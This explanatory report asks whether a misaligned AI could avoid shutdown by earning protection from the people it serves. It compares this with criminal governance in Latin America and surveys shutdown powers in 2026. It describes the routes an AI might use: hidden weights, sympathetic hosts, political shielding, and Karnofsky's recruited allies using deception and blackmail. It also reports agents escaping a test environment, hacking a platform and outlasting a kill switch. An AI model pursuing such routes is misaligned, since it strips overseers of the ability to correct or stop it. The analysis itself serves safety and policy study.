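# Whether a Misaligned AI Could Buy Human Protection from Shutdown by Serving Communities

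## What would it mean for an AI to buy protection from shutdown?

Developers can switch off the AI systems they run, and governments have begun to claim a say in this, but the people who use a system may not want it gone. Suppose an authority orders a system off because it has been working towards some harmful end, but several thousand people have come to depend on it. It finds them paid work, settles quarrels between neighbours, fills in benefit claims, and keeps some of them company at night. One of these people knows which machine it runs on and keeps quiet. Another owns the machine and leaves it running. A few hundred write to their representatives. If these people cause the order to fail, or delay it by a year, the system has bought protection with its services.

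Nobody in this example has to strike a bargain with the system, or even know about its harmful goal. The word "buy" fits because people protect the system in return for benefits, rather than because of threats or arguments. Argument is the more familiar worry. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) responds to the common claim that people could simply unplug a dangerous system, partly by arguing that an AI might convince its overseers not to. An overseer convinced in this way no longer believes in the danger, whereas someone who depends on the system for rent money may believe in it fully and still prefer that the authorities wait until next year to shut the system down.

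A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and the public did not intend and would reject, even if it gives thousands of people honest and useful help. Shutdown means permanently ending a system's operation, by its developer's decision or an authority's order. A suspension of some weeks does not count as shutdown, though it does show who is able to turn the system off. Enforcement is whatever developers, courts, police or regulators do to carry out a shutdown despite resistance.

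How hard it is to enforce a shutdown depends largely on who has the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Where the system runs

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is the easiest to stop, because the developer has to do little more than decide to switch it off. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights in the United States, while customers worldwide use the models through cloud services and other firms' products. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models,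 Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5.21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and by the end of the evening the company had disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, to ensure it complied.

Neither model was misaligned in the sense above. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected publicly that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it complied. However attached those people were to Fable 5, none of them had the means to keep it running. Only someone who can change the developer's or the authority's decision, or an insider who smuggles out a copy of the weights, can protect a model in this position.

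A developer can't shut down a model alone once other people hold the weights, whether they downloaded open weights, licensed the model or stole the file. If the developer closes its own service and deletes its own copy, every other copy still works. Anyone who wants the model gone must find every holder and make them stop using it, so holders may protect the model just by carrying on as before. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news report from November 2026, covers a California state proposal for emergency shutdown orders and notes its admission that models already deployed on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

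The remaining possibility is an agent that runs without authorization on machines it does not own. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software much as a person would. Agents have already broken into other systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* recounts how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models broke out of their test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with several agents leaving one another messages on defunct webpages and old wikis. It also describes an OpenAI agent that kept running after staff used its kill switch, until someone stopped it by hand. The article mentions no human helpers in either episode. If there were any, their help would resemble what a fugitive gets from neighbours. The owner of a machine, or an acquaintance of the owner,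 would notice something odd and not report it, and an owner who found the agent and let it stay would become its host.

### Who might help, and how

A protector is a person, firm or government that helps an AI system avoid shutdown. It can do this by hiding the system (concealing it, its weights or its location), hosting it (running it on the protector's own machines), or shielding it politically (using lawful pressure to stop or delay enforcement). One protector may well do more than one of these. A host can operate openly, for instance in a country whose government doesn't object.

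These forms of protection differ most in the burden they place on the protector. Someone who hides a system from the authorities usually has to deceive people with a right to know, and risks punishment if discovered. Hosting a system may be legal until the host receives an order, but it requires hardware and electricity. Political shielding is legal by definition and often requires no more than a signature from each individual.

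The June order against Anthropic drew lawful pressure of this kind within two days. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American firms and government agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, following a review of the security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The letter may have had little to do with this, since Anthropic's technical staff were in talks with officials from the first weekend. The signatories were also defending a model they thought safe. But people who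 wrongly believed a misaligned system to be safe could use the same channel, and an official reading their letter could not easily tell the two cases apart.

The table lists what each protector could attempt, not how likely each attempt is or how well it would work.

| Protector | Hiding | Hosting | Political shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Keep quiet about a machine on which the system runs | Run downloaded weights at home or on rented servers | Write to representatives, protest, vote |
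| Employees | Take out a copy of the weights, or report a shutdown that never happened | Run the system on an employer's spare machines | Sign open letters, threaten to resign |
| Companies | Conceal copies from inspectors | Serve the model from their own data centres | Lobby, or contest the order in court |
| Governments | Keep a copy in a secret facility | Run the model on state computers | Decline to order a shutdown, or press another government to drop one |

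Not every kind of protection in the table is available to every system. Users of a model that runs on its developer's servers can offer only the kind in the last column, because they don't hold the weights and everybody knows where the servers are. Users of an open-weights model can offer all three. Political shielding looks like the weakest prospect for an unauthorized agent, since its supporters would have to openly defend something that had broken into other people's computers, and they would help it more by keeping quiet.

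### Who can order a shutdown

The developer is usually the one that shuts a model down, and it can do so for any reason, including cost. Courts can order a company to stop an activity, but they can also delay a shutdown by suspending an official order while the company contests it. The California proposal would keep a shutdown order in force during the company's appeal, apparently to prevent such delays.

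In the European Union, the power belongs to the European Commission and is narrower than "shutdown" suggests. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its supply on the market, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026. Its requests are backed by fines, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

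A provider that wants to keep its model on sale has room to negotiate. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

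The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, set further limits. "Making available on the market" refers to commercial supply within the Union, so a model that its provider withdrew there could keep running in Texas or Singapore. "Recall" includes disabling a system that its professional users already have, but the Act defines the term for AI systems, while Article 93 applies it to models. It is unclear how a provider would recall weights that a hundred thousand people had downloaded. Under these definitions, someone who runs such a copy at home for private purposes seems to be neither a "provider" nor a "deployer", and a request to the original provider would not bind that person.

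The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The order against Anthropic rested on export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use the two models and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Reddie considers the legal authority unsettled because export rules govern things that cross a border, and it is unclear what crosses one when a customer abroad queries a model in an American data centre.

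Congress is considering a more direct instrument, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to 20 million dollars a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train, and an operator that offers such a system to others must have earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous year.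 A club of users who ran a copy for one another at no charge would apparently fall outside the bill, however dangerous the model. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in would apparently fall outside it too, since the bill covers neither unreleased systems nor incidents that begin inside a structured test.

Anthropic has lobbied for a different arrangement. Under its draft, the Commerce Department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt a model's release. No other federal body could issue such an order. Lawmakers are still arguing over who should have the power to shut down an AI, and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that it remains unclear what would be turned off and when anyone would be justified in doing so. This uncertainty would help people who want to protect an AI, because an order of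 doubtful authority is easier to delay in court and to disobey in good conscience.

### Where the idea comes from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains how an AI might use human helpers to resist shutdown in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He calls the essay's main point unoriginal and refers to chapter 6 of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He summarises Bostrom's scenario as one in which an AI quickly creates great wealth under its own control or that of human allies. Karnofsky's own scenario requires less capable AIs. They have roughly human abilities, but there are a great many of them, and he assumes for the sake of argument that they cooperate against humanity.

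In an appendix, Karnofsky addresses the objection that people could turn off the servers. He grants that this would be a real difficulty for the AIs, because most of the hardware is in a few places that humans could shut down or attack. The AIs would therefore need property where their servers were safe, and human allies could rent or buy it for them. In return, the AIs could offer valuable inventions, instructions for making a lot of money, or a promise of better treatment once they were in charge. They could also use deception and blackmail. The property would belong to a human on paper, so the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong. Karnofsky also suggests that the AIs could make a deal with a government. In time, such a base might have enough allies and destructive power that people would hesitate to attack it.

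He also describes a smaller case, closer to present systems. A single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts earning money. From outside, the operation looks like a firm renting computers to run trading strategies. Cold Takes presents all of this as necessarily speculative examples of how evasion might happen.

Karnofsky's allies are people recruited to do a job, and in the smaller case a handful would be enough. The example of an AI that helps people with benefit claims and keeps them company on lonely evenings involves many more people. Most of them are bystanders who aren't paid directly and could mainly offer silence and votes. Karnofsky's essay offers no evidence on whether ordinary services could win that support from a whole community.

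Criminal governance, in which a criminal group sets and enforces rules for people in a place where a state also rules, offers some evidence. Gangs and mafias harm the public and face a state that wants to stop them, yet they still find shelter among people they serve. Researchers can observe which services earn protection, who provides it, and how long it lasts once the police arrive, while in the case of AI they can only make assumptions.

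## How do criminal groups turn services into protection?

The political scientist Benjamin Lessing, in *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020), defines criminal governance as "the imposition of rules or restriction on behavior by a criminal organization". By this definition, a gang that only sells drugs on a corner does not govern the street. Lessing also excludes pure extortion, where the only rule is to pay, and groups that hand out benefits without imposing any rules, which he considers closer to philanthropy. He suspects that few real groups fit either description.

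The state is still present in these places. Residents vote, pay taxes and call the police about problems that the gang doesn't deal with. Police can generally enter whenever they choose, though they may have to fight their way in. Lessing contrasts this with rebel groups, which usually govern zones they control almost exclusively. Criminal groups seldom try to replace the state, and some want some of its services to return. After the Okaida prison gang took over a violent neighbourhood in João Pessoa, Brazil, it banned crimes against social workers so that they would feel safe enough to resume their visits. Because the police could raid it at any time, a gang in this position needs protection more than a rebel army with its own territory does.

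*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the newest estimate of how many people live with criminal governance, based on a 2020 opinion survey of 18 countries in the region with 1,000 to 1,200 respondents in each. Interviewers asked whether gangs or other organized criminal groups were present where the respondent lived and, if so, what those groups did. Across the region, 14% of respondents said the groups kept order or kept crime down, with national figures from 5% to 26%. That corresponds to 77 to 101 million people, or 67 to 90 million after the researchers reweighted the samples to make them more representative.

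Some of these people may never have received an order from a gang, since the question was about the place rather than the respondent. A few may have been thinking of their whole city. Uribe and colleagues still think the survey missed more cases than it wrongly counted, partly because interviewers struggle to enter the areas that gangs control most tightly. Lessing's worldwide estimate is much rougher, at tens if not hundreds of millions of people.

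### What Medellín's gangs do and what they charge

Evidence from Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, is unusually detailed because researchers have questioned both the gangs and the people who live under them. For *Gang Rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 70 members and leaders of 30 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. They counted 380 neighbourhood gangs, known locally as combos. By the journal version, which has the same title, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) had interviewed 140 members of 79 groups and estimated that there were about 350 combos in the city and 400 in the metropolitan area.

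The city is prosperous, collects plenty of tax and has about as many police per head as Los Angeles. Even so, virtually every low- and middle-income neighbourhood has a combo. A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members and often controls only a few square blocks. It makes most of its money from a local monopoly on selling cocaine and marijuana. Combos that also charge for protection use perhaps 10 to 20% of their staff to collect the fees and provide the services.

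The survey asked how often the state and the combo each stepped in when any of 17 things went wrong, from a robbery to a noisy neighbour. The researchers turned the answers into a score, in which 0 means never, 0.33 occasionally, 0.66 frequently and 1 always. The state averaged 0.41 and the combo 0.33 (0.34 in the journal version's table), so neither is very reliable. In 31% of neighbourhoods, though, residents found the combo more responsive than the state. The journal version gives these scores for some of the problems that households reported:

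| Problem | State | Combo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is making noise | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| There is domestic violence | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Two drunks fight on the street | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Someone is mugged on the street | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Children fight on the street | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Someone refuses to pay a big debt | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The combo's lead over the state is largest on unpaid debts, where the state does little. The combo is also easier to reach. In the 2021 version, 67% of respondents said it was easy to contact, against 63% for the police and 32% for the mayor's office. The gap with the police was wider on speed: 58% said the combo responded quickly, against 41% for the police and 27% for the mayor's office. The combo is always available, while most city offices close in the evenings and on Colombia's many public holidays, and a large share of contract staff don't work in December and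 January.

Combos also do things the state can't or won't do. A combo may throw an abusive husband out of the neighbourhood the same day, without a hearing. Some openly settle disputes in favour of whoever hired them or has the best connections, and residents have few ways to hold them to account.

Many combos charge a weekly fee for this, which residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. The median payment is about one US dollar for a household and two for a business, or roughly 3% of the business's profits, compared with about 6% for city taxes. Although 85% of respondents said that the combo charged fees in their neighbourhood, only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents in those neighbourhoods said that they paid. Combos also impose fines. One community leader said that anyone who gets into a fight owes between 100,000 and 500,000 pesos, whoever started it.

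Although 89% of businesses disapproved of these fees, only 27% thought them too high, while 54% thought city taxes too high. Some of this tolerance is doubtless caution, since about half of respondents expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay. But a similar pattern appears across the region. Uribe and colleagues found that people who reported criminal governance were less likely to say that their local group practised extortion, even though many governing groups collect money. They conjecture that keeping order makes the charges look legitimate.

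### What the gang gets in return

Several combo leaders told Blattman and colleagues that the fees were not their main reason for governing. Some took pride in the work or enjoyed the respect, but the leaders repeatedly said they governed to protect themselves and their drug profits from the police and rivals. The 2021 version calls part of this benefit "returns to loyalty", meaning what a group gains from residents' goodwill beyond the fees it charges them, such as silence and shelter.

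Residents who value a combo's services can protect it most easily by not denouncing it, which means not telling the authorities who or where a wanted party is. One combo leader said, "The community shields you according to your behavior." A public prosecutor likewise said that combos work hard to win people over, and that this is why witnesses against them are so hard to find. But frightened people also keep quiet, so the lack of witnesses doesn't prove that residents are grateful.

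Some residents go further and warn the combo when police are coming. A warning takes a neighbour little effort but may give the combo time to move its drugs. During conflicts, combos pay their own members to watch for police and rivals, and friendly neighbours serve as extra lookouts.

Taking a gang member into one's home is a much larger favour, because the household risks a search and perhaps prosecution. One combo member said that when people feel comfortable and grateful, they take in a gang member who is hiding from the police, and may even come out to defend him. The interviews don't establish how often this happens.

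A combo that stops fights and thefts can also benefit even if nobody is trying to help it, because residents have less reason to call the police. This matters a lot to a drug seller, since a visiting patrol can scare off customers, demand a bribe or seize the stock. Disorder also leads senior officers to press the local police for a crackdown. One combo had its headquarters across the road from a police station whose officers knew where its drug corners were and who worked there. A member explained why the police left it alone: "if nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us and let us work."

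Bribing police gives combos another reason to keep the streets calm. A former prison-gang leader explained that combos make deals with the regular patrol officers, but that serious disorder brings in officers who are not part of the deal. Combos especially want to avoid murders and gang wars, which bring in specialized outside units that they cannot easily intimidate or bribe.

This account relies heavily on what criminals told researchers, and the criminals had reasons to make themselves look popular. The researchers could interview only those willing to talk, about half of whom were in prison. Some interviewees hoped for negotiations with the government and complained that officials underestimated their strength. The researchers tried to confirm most points with two or three sources, but they say nobody can trust such interviews entirely.

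The fees combos charge are a partial test of whether they depend on their neighbours, since a gang that does should go easy on people who could denounce it. The researchers heard roughly that. One member said his combo left some grocers alone because they might go to the police if pressed to pay. Another said his combo asked nothing of businesses that were doing badly. Bus drivers, by contrast, pay steep fees for little or no service in almost every territory their routes cross. The drivers and owners come from elsewhere, and residents take little notice of how the combo treats them. But bus companies also handle a lot of cash, which would make them attractive targets anyway.

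In the journal version, Blattman and colleagues are more doubtful than the leaders were that governing earns loyalty. Residents do tend to trust the combo more in neighbourhoods where it governs more, with a correlation of 0.55, but combos may find it easier to govern where people already like them. A comparison better suited to separating cause from effect showed no evidence that governing made residents more loyal. The leaders may have overestimated their popularity, or their services may only have offset some of the resentment that drug selling causes. The researchers now think it more plausible that governing protects combos by giving the police fewer reasons to come. They could not test this directly because Medellín has no data on where its police go and how they respond.

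If gangs benefit mostly from gratitude, an AI system trying to avoid shutdown would need people willing to take risks for it. If they benefit mostly from a lack of complaints, the system might only need to give its users no reason to contact a regulator, which could work even with users who feel nothing for it. But a lack of complaints would do little to protect the system once a regulator had found the problem by other means.

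### Why a gang may govern more when the state does

One would expect a gang to lose business when the state improves its own services. Blattman and colleagues built a model to show when the opposite can happen. In the model a gang and the state both supply protection on a block. The state's amount, *s*, is fixed from outside, and the gang chooses its own amount, *q*, to make its payoff as large as possible:

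payoff = (a − βq − γs)q − cq + ρ(q, s)π

The bracket is the price residents will pay for one unit of the gang's protection. It starts at *a* and falls by β for each unit the gang supplies and by γ for each unit the state supplies. The value of γ is near 1 if residents readily accept the state's service in place of the gang's, and near 0 if they hardly do. So far, the model treats the gang as an ordinary firm competing with the state, with a cost of *c* per unit.

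The last term covers what the gang gains from governing besides fees. π is what complete control of the block would be worth to the gang, mainly in drug profits, though it can also include benefits such as status. ρ is the share of π that the gang keeps, which rises when the gang governs more and falls when the state governs more.

The gang adds protection until a further unit would gain it nothing. If the state then supplies one more unit, the gang's best response is to change its own amount by

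(λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

Governing a little more increases the gang's share. λ is the change in that gain when the state adds its unit. If λ is positive, extra governing protects more of the gang's profits than it did before. δ is the change in the same gain as the gang itself governs more. It is normally negative, because each further unit protects less than the one before.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.5. A gang with nothing to protect except its fees has a π of 0, so its response is −0.5 divided by 2, or −0.25, which means it withdraws one unit for every four the state adds. This matches the conventional view that gangs fill gaps the state leaves and retreat when the state fills them.

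If the gang has drug profits to defend, so that λπ is 0.9 and δπ is −0.5, the top of the fraction becomes 0.4 and the bottom 2.5. The response is then +0.16, meaning the gang adds roughly one unit for every six the state adds. If λπ were only 0.3, the response would be −0.08, and the gang would still retreat, but a third as far as a gang with nothing to defend. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for Medellín.

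So the gang governs more only if λπ is larger than γ, which requires λ to be positive. To see when λ is positive, take a simple form of ρ that sets the gang's share equal to its part of all the governing on the block, q/(q + s). Suppose the gang supplies three units and the state one. A little more governing then raises the gang's share at a rate of about 0.06 per unit. When the state goes up to two units, the rate rises to 0.08, so the gang gains more from governing. If the gang supplies one unit and the state three, the rate falls from 0.19 to 0.16 when the state adds a fourth. With this form of ρ, a gang has reason to respond to the state by governing more where it already governs more than the state, and by governing less where the state governs more. Blattman and colleagues think this is probably one reason why combos govern so little in Medellín's rich neighbourhoods, although the potential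 drug profits there are high.

The model does not require residents to be loyal. The term ρπ does not distinguish between a drug corner that survives because a neighbour stayed silent and one that survives because no patrol visited. The model would therefore still apply if the leaders were wrong about their popularity, as long as orderly streets kept the police away.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Medellín's combos existed in the 1980s and 1990s but didn't sell protection then. They seem to have begun governing in the early 2000s, around the time they began selling drugs locally and so had something in the neighbourhood to defend. They also came to govern more on blocks that happened to lie closer to the police and other state services. Uribe and colleagues found that, among places with criminal groups, those groups were more likely to govern where the state was more present.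 They warn that their survey can't show why. Economic development might encourage both state and criminal governance, or the state might be reacting to the gangs.

An AI with a hidden aim would be in a similar position if serving people protected that aim. π would then correspond to the value the AI placed on its aim, and the AI could have reason to help people even at a loss, as some combo leaders said they did. It might even help more as oversight tightened.

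### Why residents keep quiet

The Medellín model focuses on the gang's choice and leaves out how residents decide whether to report a crime. *Gang Behavior, Law Enforcement, and Community Values* (Akerlof and Yellen, 1994) models that decision. In the model, the police depend on residents for information, and residents' willingness to report a crime depends partly on whether they think the police and the punishments are fair. A resident angry about a burglary may still say nothing if she expects the police to beat the suspect, or the court to send a neighbour's 17-year-old son to prison for ten years.

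The gang can therefore commit crimes up to the point at which residents would start to cooperate with the police, and it can raise that point by treating them well. For the same reason, harsher punishment can backfire. Suppose residents report 20 of every 100 crimes and each report leads to two years in prison, for a total of 40 years. The government then doubles the sentence to four years, and because some residents find this excessive, they report only eight crimes. The total falls to 32 years, so the average prison time per crime is lower under the tougher law. These figures are also invented, and the effect would not occur if most residents welcomed the longer sentences.

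On this view, a gang only has to look less unfair than the police, and a bad police force can make that much easier. In the Medellín survey, residents on average rated the combo less fair than the state, at 0.41 against 0.55. Yet only 46% agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. Many people evidently want to keep a second source of help even though they consider it less fair than the state. Lessing notes that residents sometimes inform on gangs to punish abuse, and this threat gives a gang a practical reason to treat them decently.

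Criminal groups can appear fair by enforcing predictable rules, and the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a prison gang that dominates the poor outskirts of São Paulo, has gone furthest in doing so. According to Lessing, it bans unauthorized killings and settles disputes through juries of imprisoned members. Residents therefore know roughly how a grievance will be handled, and that killing someone requires permission. The PCC manages this with only a light presence on the streets.

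*Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (2019), by Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis, draws on hundreds of documents seized from the PCC. They found careful bookkeeping, benefits for members' families and a formal disciplinary system that relied less on violence than one might expect of a drug gang. They argue that these practices help the PCC keep its authority legitimate. But the documents mostly concern the gang's own members and dealers, so they are better evidence of why people inside the organization accept its rules than of why an unconnected neighbour would keep its secrets.

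The state's own interests may protect the PCC in the neighbourhoods more than residents do by hiding it. According to Lessing, police enter these areas at will but don't challenge the gang's authority, and murders stay low. Uribe and colleagues credit the PCC with helping to turn São Paulo from Brazil's murder capital into one of its safest cities. Lessing calls the relationship symbiotic rather than simply corrupt, because gangs can bring order to prisons and poor outskirts that the state has always found hard to govern, and the state may repress them less as a result. An official who wanted to break the PCC's hold on those neighbourhoods would have to consider who would keep murders low afterwards.

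## When does a community's protection fail?

Residents may keep a gang's secrets out of gratitude or fear, and these motives should weaken under different conditions. A frightened neighbour can talk once the gang can no longer punish her, while a grateful one may keep protecting it even then, until somebody else offers her the same help or her loyalty harms her too much. The balance between gratitude and fear matters when comparing a gang with an AI system that can offer services but has no gunmen.

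### How much is gratitude and how much is fear?

The Medellín survey fits both motives. Fewer than half of residents wanted to be rid of the combo, but about half expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay its fee. In the 2021 version of *Gang Rule*, Blattman and colleagues report that another 45% expected only to lose the combo's protection.

When residents explained their answers, some said they were satisfied with the *muchachos*, or local boys. Others feared a vacuum of authority if the combo left. These residents may expect something worse to replace the combo, even if they neither like nor fear the combo itself. They might withdraw their support if they trusted the police to stay.

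These motives are hard to separate with surveys because someone afraid to talk to the police may also be afraid to talk to an interviewer. Moncada, in *Deepening Democracy under Criminal Governance*, describes an unstated rule in gang territory, "ver, oír y callar" (see, hear and shut up). He considers it rational to avoid attention where mere suspicion can bring violent punishment. A respondent who followed the rule might praise the gang, making it look more popular than it is, or deny that it does anything, making it look weaker.

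The Medellín researchers tried to reduce this problem and measure what remained. Interviewers spoke to each respondent alone, indoors and anonymously. To find out whether people were hiding payments to the combo, the researchers asked some respondents directly and had others toss a coin first. Those who tossed a coin kept the result secret and answered honestly or not depending on the result.

The interviewer can't tell from any single answer whether that person pays, but the researchers can still estimate how many people do. In a simple version of the method, everyone whose coin lands heads says yes, and everyone else tells the truth. If 55 people out of 100 say yes, about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other five come from the 50 or so who told the truth, so roughly 10% of people pay.

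In Medellín, the coin and the direct question produced similar payment rates. The researchers also looked at the roughly 7% of respondents who tended to pass or say "I don't know" when asked about the combo. If fear explained these answers, they should have been more common where the combo governed more, but they weren't. Less reassuringly, a city survey from earlier the same year found that 13% of households paid, against 7% in the researchers' own survey, although the city's data had many gaps.

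Residents' answers about their neighbours are some evidence that they weren't exaggerating their goodwill out of fear. In the journal version, residents' own trust in the combo averaged 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they put their neighbours' trust at 0.47. For the state, both figures were 0.57. Fear would be expected to produce the opposite gap, since it is safer to say that the neighbours dislike a gang than to admit disliking it oneself. But a resident who overestimates her neighbours' loyalty has more reason to worry that one of them will report her to the combo, so residents could stay quiet even after they stop supporting it.

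On the whole, people in Medellín probably told the truth about what they paid and saw. That doesn't settle why they keep quiet, because people can answer questions honestly and still be afraid.

The balance also varies from group to group. Lessing (2022), in *Criminal Governance in Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, writes that all these groups ultimately rely on coercion, but some depend more on seeming legitimate while others frequently use terror. Some groups' only rule is not to call the police. Others live off drug profits, charge residents nothing and ask only for their complicity during raids.

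Moncada compares two adjoining neighbourhoods in Mexico City, which he calls La Yogona and La Soledad. In La Soledad, several gangs fight over the drug trade, and police operations often end in gun battles. Residents avoid public places and suspect one another of working for a gang. In La Yogona, a single group, the Cartel de Tláhuac, ran the drug trade with little violence. Rumour had it that police and politicians helped. One of the cartel's leaders paid to pave streets. Residents felt safe enough to hold meetings and block busy junctions to demand a better water supply.

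Few people in either place would probably inform on a gang, but those in La Soledad have much more to fear. Moncada argues that rivalry between gangs and conflict with the state both lead gangs to watch residents more closely, partly by recruiting some of them as informants. A crackdown may therefore make people more afraid to talk at first, even if it weakens the gang later.

### Do better state services dissolve it?

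If people turn to a gang because the state neglects them, better public services should draw them away. Medellín's city government tested this idea from April 2018 to December 2019 through its Operación Convivencia programme. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, who helped design the experiment, describe it in *State-Building in the City* (2026).

The city picked 80 small areas, each with up to ten blocks, 1,000 to 3,000 residents and a combo. The researchers matched the areas in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the programme and the other to the usual services. For 20 months, each of the 40 chosen areas had its own full-time liaison officer, who registered complaints, organized events and referred people to the right office. One officer normally covers about 540 blocks. Residents could also meet officials at two local assemblies a year and a weekend street festival, and a task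 force at city hall was supposed to act on their complaints. The programme did not change policing. The researchers estimated the overall increase in attention at roughly five-fold in 2021 and at least ten-fold in the published version.

The researchers expected the programme to take business away from the combos, but it did not reduce the combos' role in keeping order or their standing with residents. On average, people barely noticed the extra attention, and their opinion of the state hardly changed.

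In places that the state already governed relatively well, its legitimacy, a measure combining trust, fairness and satisfaction, rose by roughly 10%, and reported crime and emergency calls about disorder fell by about 40%. Nothing improved where the combo had been relatively strong. Liaison officers in areas with little state governance reported about twice as many broken promises by the city. One officer gathered more than 60 residents for an assembly, but "no one from the city showed up". The combos kept their role and standing even in the areas that improved.

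The gangs, known as combos, had little reason to resist. Two-thirds of the liaison officers reported no interference, and most of the rest said that gang members only watched. Combos worry mainly about police and rarely object to someone who gets a playground repaired.

Blattman and colleagues caution that 20 months may have been too short, or the programme too weak, to provoke a response from the combos. This is also one experiment in one city, and the contrast between well-governed and neglected areas rests on only about 40 areas of each type. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of roughly 4 to 10%, so it could have missed a drop of a few per cent in gang rule.

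### Thirty years closer to the police

A second study covers a much longer period and does involve the police. In 1987, Medellín's council divided the city's six districts into 16 smaller ones, called *comunas*, which created 13 new internal borders. Police stations and the offices that settle disputes or help families in trouble now served only their own comuna. Neighboring blocks on opposite sides of a new border could therefore be at very different distances from the police stations and offices that served them. Anyone could still cross the border to use a school or clinic.

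The difference mattered more as the city expanded these services. Spending on the civilian security agency rose from about $2 per resident in 1985 to more than $50 three decades later, and the number of police per resident more than doubled. For the journal version of *Gang Rule*, Blattman and colleagues paired blocks within 300 metres of a new border and used their 2019 survey to test whether people on the closer side reported more governing by the state, the combo or both. They left out borders that followed rivers or ridges because those features might have affected gangs in other ways.

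The table gives their estimates for a block 400 metres closer to its police station and municipal offices, the median difference. Accessibility means how easy each side was to contact and how fast it responded.

| Outcome in 2019 | Change | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| How often the state responds to problems | +11% | No |
| How often the combo responds to problems | +24% | Yes |
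| Accessibility of the state | +12% | Borderline |
| Accessibility of the combo | +18% | Yes |
| Legitimacy of the state | +1% | No |
| Legitimacy of the combo | +5% | No |

The 24% figure comes from a rise of 0.019 on the 0-to-1 scale for every 100 metres. Over 400 metres that is 0.076, or about 24% of the average score of 0.32. The 2021 version reported about a fifth more state services and a fifth more gang rule on blocks half a kilometre closer, along with a better opinion of the state. The rise in gang rule held up in the later analysis, but the evidence for better state services was weaker.

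The combos responded most near places likely to become profitable drug markets, and hardly at all far from them. This fits the Medellín model, in which a gang governs more if it has other income to protect. Near these places, however, people on blocks closer to the state had a lower opinion of the combo, even though it did more for them. The researchers think residents dislike the drug trade and the disorder it brings.

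The design has weaknesses. Nobody recorded where gangs operated block by block before 1987, so the researchers cannot prove that the paired blocks began with similar gangs and have to assume that the council didn't draw its borders around gang territory. Many combos also operate on both sides of a border, so a combo that concentrates on the streets nearest the police station may be neglecting others. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that gangs governed more across the city overall.

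The two studies are consistent with each other. The combos ignored the short programme because it didn't threaten their drug sales. Police nearby for 30 years did threaten those sales, so the combos responded by governing more. A better-resourced state didn't push them out in either case.

Blattman and colleagues suggest cutting the combos' income instead, for instance by legalizing marijuana or treating addiction. They note that prosecutors credited the defeat of the American mafia partly to the gradual loss of its main sources of income, such as loansharking. But they warn that a combo with less income to protect might treat its neighbours worse.

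### Can it survive a determined crackdown?

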